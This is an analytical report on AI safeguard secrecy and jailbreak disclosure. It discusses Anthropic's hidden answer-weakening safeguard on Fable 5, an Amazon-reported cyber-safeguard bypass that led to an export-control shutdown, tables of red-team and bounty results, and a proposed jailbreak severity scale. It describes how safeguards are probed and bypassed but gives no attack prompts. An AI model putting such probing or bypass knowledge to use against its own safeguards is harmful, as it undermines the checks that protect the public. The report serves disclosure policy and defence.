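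Visible fallbacks don't make testing easy either. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers could separate the two models' work, but only by searching the logs.

Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He said this would increase Anthropic's power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

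Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards partly answers Howard, since it gives a reason to treat other laboratories differently. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead might have built much the same safeguard. Because Anthropic hid the safeguard's decisions, outsiders couldn't see whose work it affected, which made it harder for them to tell which explanation was right.

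### Was hiding it worth anything?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained its choice. Anthropic reasoned that an invisible safeguard is harder to probe, so the company could ship a narrower one quickly, with very few false positives.

Attackers can still probe a safeguard that weakens answers, because they can learn from the drop in quality. The system card had announced the safeguard, so a rival laboratory could have tested for it with problems the laboratory had already solved. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of such problems, but only 60% when the safeguard is active. The laboratory could probably detect the difference with about 80 problems with the safeguard active and 80 without it. This is much slower than detecting a visible fallback, which takes a single request, but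 it would still cost little for a company that trains large models.

Anthropic could have made the safeguard harder to detect by weakening the answers less. To detect a drop from 80% to 75%, the laboratory would need about 1,100 problems of each kind, but it would also lose much less by using the model. A startup with one broken system and no collection of solved problems would struggle to detect either version. The safeguard would therefore probably have stayed hidden longest from the users Anthropic had least reason to hinder.

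Making the drop subtle was also technically difficult. Anthropic's system card reports that early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning and show apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress. A visibly struggling model would also have helped anyone looking for the safeguard to detect it.

The argument about false positives is stronger, but it leaves out how much harm each one does. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 300 requests in 100,000 and an invisible one wrongly flags only 10. The invisible safeguard does less harm overall only if each of its mistakes does less than 30 times as much harm as a mistake by the visible one. A user who trusts a deliberately weakened answer could lose an afternoon, compared with perhaps a minute for a user who sees a fallback.

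Developers also learn about false positives from complaints. Biologists could complain about Fable 5's visible blocks, and Anthropic later reduced the blocks sharply. Users can't report a mistake if they don't know that a safeguard was applied, so Anthropic's own measurements would have been almost the only evidence for the claim of very few false positives.

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, saying that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time. Goldman quotes the company's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic didn't estimate how many, so outsiders couldn't weigh the additional false positives against the harm that visibility prevented.

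The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about competition, since Anthropic still restricted the same kind of work. Willison welcomed the visibility but said dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better.

Disclosure had been poor even before the reversal, because Anthropic described the safeguard in detail only in a 319-page document. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that AI companies pledge not to change a model's behaviour invisibly without disclosing it, and that employees feel free to report violations. That pledge alone would have allowed the Fable 5 safeguard, which Anthropic did disclose. Forethought therefore adds that companies should announce such measures prominently, and that outside verification should eventually follow. A company could make the announcement in its launch post. Outside verification matters more for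 safeguards that leave no trace a user could check.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described it as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

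The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to take a security problem seriously. Outsiders could therefore infer little from Amazon's role about how bad the problem was.

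The directive didn't explain the government's concern in detail. According to Anthropic, officials had provided only verbal evidence, and the company had to infer which report had prompted the order. Its first statement said that the bypass had revealed a small number of known, minor software flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code, which the first statement didn't mention, makes the bypass sound more serious.

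### What testers had already found

The public had some evidence about the safeguards because Anthropic's system card had described the tests before launch. Most outside testers tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute tested the final launch version.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks |
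| UK AI Security Institute | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a longer attack, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One browser exploit, and success on several simpler tasks |
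| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |

The bounties probably made the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they were, because participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The UK institute warned that its times were interim results and didn't measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

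The institute's jailbreak appears at least as broad as the one Amazon reported, because it covered both finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had published the institute's result on launch day, three days before the order. It had also written that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable. A narrow bypass soon after launch was consistent with that statement. The government may have had other evidence that made Amazon's finding more alarming, but it didn't publish any with the order.

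### Judging a report that nobody could read

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the models that found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, so an attacker would have gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to produce it.

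This comparison is better evidence that the reported results were harmless than that the bypass was. If eight weaker models all succeed at a task, the task is too easy to show what a stronger model could do. A more informative test would apply the same bypass to flaws that only Fable 5's underlying model can find. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no capability unique to that model, but its statement didn't include results from such a test.

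Anthropic had privately shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She judged the behaviour to be ordinary defensive work that no fix could remove without making the model worse for defenders. Her expertise makes this judgement valuable, but Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, and others couldn't check her account against it.

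Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report. They may still have been right, because it is reasonable to believe that no narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a widely used model. Their letter was evidence about that general view, but it wasn't evidence about how serious this bypass was.

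The usual reason to keep an unrepaired bypass secret is that attackers could use it. That reason was also weaker here, because the public could not use Fable 5 after 12 June. Attackers might still have prepared for the model's return or tried the method on other models, which is a good reason to withhold the method itself. Anthropic or the government could have published the results without the method, including which capabilities the model had shown and how weaker models compared. Anthropic's post of 30 June did roughly this, but by then the government had lifted the controls.

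### The price of the repair

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the few remaining cases the model might give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

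That percentage describes one technique. Someone who doesn't have the technique can't repeat the measurement or test how well the classifier handles variations on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, could do both. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had found both the old and new versions of the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, testers in the department that issued the order thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The public has only Anthropic's account of that finding, without the test results behind it.

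The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic again gave no figure. On a service that handles ten million coding requests a day, blocking an extra 0.1% would mean 10,000 more interruptions, and an extra 2% would mean 200,000. Stopping a bypass that offered attackers little might justify 10,000 more interruptions a day, but probably not 200,000.

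Moussouris had expected this drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to use a weaker model for defensive work, while attackers could use foreign or open models. She ended by rejecting security through obscurity. But she objects mostly to how much the classifier blocks, and publishing the classifier in full wouldn't reduce that. Publishing the false-positive rate would at least let defenders see how often the repair blocks legitimate work.

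### Two cases at one company

Neither dispute shows how much protection secrecy gives. The hidden safeguard was in use for only a few days, so nobody found out how long rivals would have taken to notice it or whether it would have slowed them down. Anthropic abandoned it after public criticism, not because attackers had defeated it. In the second dispute, Anthropic and CAISI studied the bypass while the model was unavailable to the public, so the case is a poor guide to how long the same secret would have lasted if people had been using the model.

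Politics may also have affected the suspension. Senator Mark Warner said that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic, and questioned whether security concerns were the real reason for the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the eventual settlement a fragile truce. The government might have asked a company it was on better terms with to fix the same bypass, instead of issuing an export control order.

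The first case is known only because Anthropic described the safeguard in its system card. A developer that weakened answers without saying so would have faced no criticism unless someone detected it or an employee disclosed it. The lack of similar disputes at other companies is therefore weak evidence that they don't use hidden safeguards.

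## How jailbreaks are reported and when they are published

The Amazon report behind Fable 5's suspension described a weakness in the safeguards. A developer can decide whether to disclose a weakness separately from whether to disclose the safeguards' design. For example, it could publish its classifier's entire design but keep each jailbreak secret until after fixing it. Developers have less control over whether weaknesses stay secret, because an outsider often finds a jailbreak first and can report it, post it, sell it or do nothing.

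### Coordinated disclosure

The question of when to publish a jailbreak also arises for software flaws. Software companies and researchers fought over it for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker first, allows an agreed time for repair, typically a few months, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, the finder can tell the others privately before publication or ask a coordinator to do it. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this work since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that under this system no single company can permanently suppress a finding.

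A privately reported flaw sometimes becomes public before it is fixed. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives an estimate that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable to it. A security team at Alibaba reported it privately to Apache, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. According to the software company JFrog, a working exploit appeared on Twitter on 9 December. Apache released a fix the next day, according to the security company Rapid7, but every organisation that used Log4j still had to install it.

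### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to pinpoint than software flaws but can be easy to exploit, so some disclosure practices have to change.

Choosing a publication date can be harder when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each developer has to repair its own safeguards. Log4Shell also affected many companies, but Apache could write one fix for all of them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems. Suppose four developers need 5, 10, 20 and 60 days to block the same jailbreak. If the finder publishes after 20 days, attackers can use the published method against the fourth model for another 40 days. If the finder waits for all four developers, the jailbreak isn't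 published until day 60, even though three of them were ready by day 20.

A software patch usually removes the flaw and takes nothing away from users, but a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique only most of the time, and it blocks some harmless requests too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that developers often have to overcorrect by blocking harmless requests in order to withstand strong attacks. Because the repair is incomplete, attackers can still use a jailbreak that is published afterward. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, roughly what Anthropic reported after its June repair, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

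The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on what attackers can do without it. A jailbreak that gets a model to write a simple attack program matters little if an unrestricted model will write the same program. Its severity can therefore fall when such a model becomes available, even if the jailbreak still works. By contrast, a flaw that lets strangers take over a server is serious whatever other software exists.

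### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have given the fullest public account of the reporting channels. Barton-Cooper is a researcher who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They know the channels from experience, but they would also benefit from better terms. The table shows how they described the channels in August 2026.

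| Developer | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who can submit | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People it admits to a bounty programme, under a confidentiality agreement | Only with consent |
| Anthropic | The same | The same | Only with consent, even after repair |
| Anthropic, for Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | Anyone, without pay or a confidentiality agreement | Once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
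| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None under their vulnerability disclosure programmes | Nobody | No terms |

A bounty programme pays outsiders for flaws they report. Confidentiality makes sense while a jailbreak that elicits help with weapons still works, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the confidentiality agreements finders sign have no end date. They also find it unclear whether a finder who has signed one may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic explicitly allows this under its cyber programme.

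They suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks because the government's order put it under pressure there. The subject matter could also explain part of the difference. Defenders who learn that a model finds software flaws can fix those flaws, but hardly anyone can do much with news of a working jailbreak for biological weapons. This would justify a long embargo for biology, but not permanent silence about a jailbreak having once existed.

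Google has argued that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reason, since some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. One unanswered email is weak evidence of how the company treats reports in general, but a finder who gets no reply has no other channel for reporting the jailbreak.

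Developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that the industry body's member companies signed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and worrying capabilities. Its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum's *Progress Update* calls the agreement voluntary, so a developer that learns of a jailbreak affecting a rival can apparently decide whether to pass it on, and outsiders can't see how often members do so.

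According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, publications about AI and cyber threats can themselves create security risks, so experts review all such material before publication. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against combining information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism built for all three may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. On that view, a private exchange between companies can work well for fixing problems and still leave the public uninformed.

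### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

How long to keep a jailbreak secret depends partly on its severity, which developers have mostly graded themselves, using criteria that finders can't see. Quartz (2026) reports that after Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic drafted a public scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in its Glasswing programme. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

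| Axis | Scores lowest when | Scores highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
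| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance when the developer has no quick repair, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and one that yields a harmless demonstration found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

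Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the score depends on the date. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find this flaw in early December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only that one flaw, its breadth would have been zero, which could have held the total down. Assessors could still have raised the level, because a newly found critical flaw in widely used software can be severe enough on its own. The same jailbreak with the same result today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

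This means the case for keeping a cyber jailbreak secret weakens over time. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so a jailbreak that unlocks a unique capability in June may unlock very little that attackers can't get elsewhere by the following January. If assessors also count what attackers can get from other companies' poorly protected models, the same reasoning has an odd result, because one developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks.

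### Could a developer lower its score by keeping quiet?

Under the draft, publishing a jailbreak could raise its score. Suppose a jailbreak scores a combined 7 on the other three axes, and discoverability runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The total is 7 while a trusted finder keeps the method confidential and 11 once somebody posts it. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger, because fewer people can use a method that only one outsider knows.

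It is less reasonable as a measure of how well the safeguards work. A developer could improve its record by getting more finders to promise confidentiality, without fixing anything. One finder's promise also doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same technique. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone does, the cumulative chance is 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. Under Anthropic's wording, a technique that is very easy to find gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so an easy technique reported in confidence seems to qualify for both.

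The draft may also give an impatient finder a reason to publish. If a developer repairs the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a finder who reported one confidentially could move it up the queue by posting the method. Developers could avoid both problems by giving each jailbreak two scores, one for the present and one for when the method becomes public, and using the second to set repair deadlines.

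Other scales use different criteria. CNAS proposes four axes. One of them, "diffusion", measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, so it has much the same effect as discoverability. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique affects. Anthropic's draft has no axis for this, though it matters a lot for deciding whom to tell.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines. The government replaced that rule in 2026 because the scores don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. A jailbreak score would have similar limits, since the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls live infrastructure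 than on a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also argues that the companies whose models are being graded shouldn't own the scale, and that it would be better as part of a scoring project at OWASP, a software security foundation. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system on 10 November 2026 for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This scale wouldn't answer the objection about ownership, because the Forum's members are AI developers too.

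### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. They say confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Finders should be free to tell governments and other affected developers before then. Developers should also publish their grading criteria and, ideally, let finders appeal to an independent expert. Bounties should run all year, since some now open for only a month or two, and the Forum's members should publish how much they use its sharing agreement.

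Their longer-term proposal is a clearing house, an independent organisation to which a finder would submit a jailbreak once. It would verify the finder's identity, grade the report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how long repairs take.

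FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026, is an early version of the intake stage. It sends reports about AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process, but it works only if developers respond to the reports CERT/CC forwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some developers may prefer not to respond, partly because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular failure to respond.

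CNAS would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise publication. This might have settled the argument over Amazon's report within days, because officials would have had a test result to act on. But the agencies could also refuse publication, and the National Security Agency has an interest in flaws it can use against foreign targets. An independent clearing house would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would depend on developers for money and cooperation. Either body would hold a large collection of unrepaired jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for attackers.

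The British authorities have been more cautious. When the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties were new, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security reports that the post drew on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. The agencies welcomed the bounties but warned that sorting reports can take a lot of time. If a developer spends half an hour on each report and 2% are real, it spends 25 hours sorting for every real jailbreak. The agencies advised developers to clearly define success, fix known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

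The agencies did not take a side on publication, although Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, suggests they did. They left open how public such programmes should be, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use.

### Early publication and permanent silence

The case against early publication is strong. Anyone can copy a posted prompt, including people who could never have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Research on ordinary software flaws found that attacks spread faster when finders announced a flaw to everyone at once. Even the critics of confidentiality agreements say that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post before developers have fixed it.

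Permanent silence causes different harms. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the finder is allowed to tell only the first, which repairs it in ten days. If each of the others has a 1% chance per day of discovering it independently, the jailbreak keeps working on their models for about 100 days on average before they begin a repair. Customers and governments also can't tell a developer that had one serious jailbreak last year from one that had thirty. Requiring silence can also drive away the people developers need to find jailbreaks. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of Hacker News objected to the confidentiality terms, and one who was interested in the area said that signing was a lot to ask. Some finders skip the bounties and post their jailbreaks on X.

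The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen after a repair. Developers can reasonably argue that repairs are incomplete and that a published method, with small changes, may still work on their own model or someone else's. That is a reason to withhold the method for longer, but not to hide that the jailbreak existed, what it unlocked or how long the repair took, since attackers can do very little with those facts.

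Outside testers already publish how often each model's safeguards fail without publishing their test questions, as Gray Swan does in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. Customers and regulators can use these figures, but Google can't fix a jailbreak from a percentage, so it still needs to receive the method privately.

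FAR.AI reports the attacker's cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models under the same conditions in July. An attacker could reliably break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. By August, however, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The companies whose models held in the July test pay for jailbreaks, while the other two exclude them from their disclosure programmes. With only four companies, though, the difference in results may just reflect how much each one spends on safeguards.
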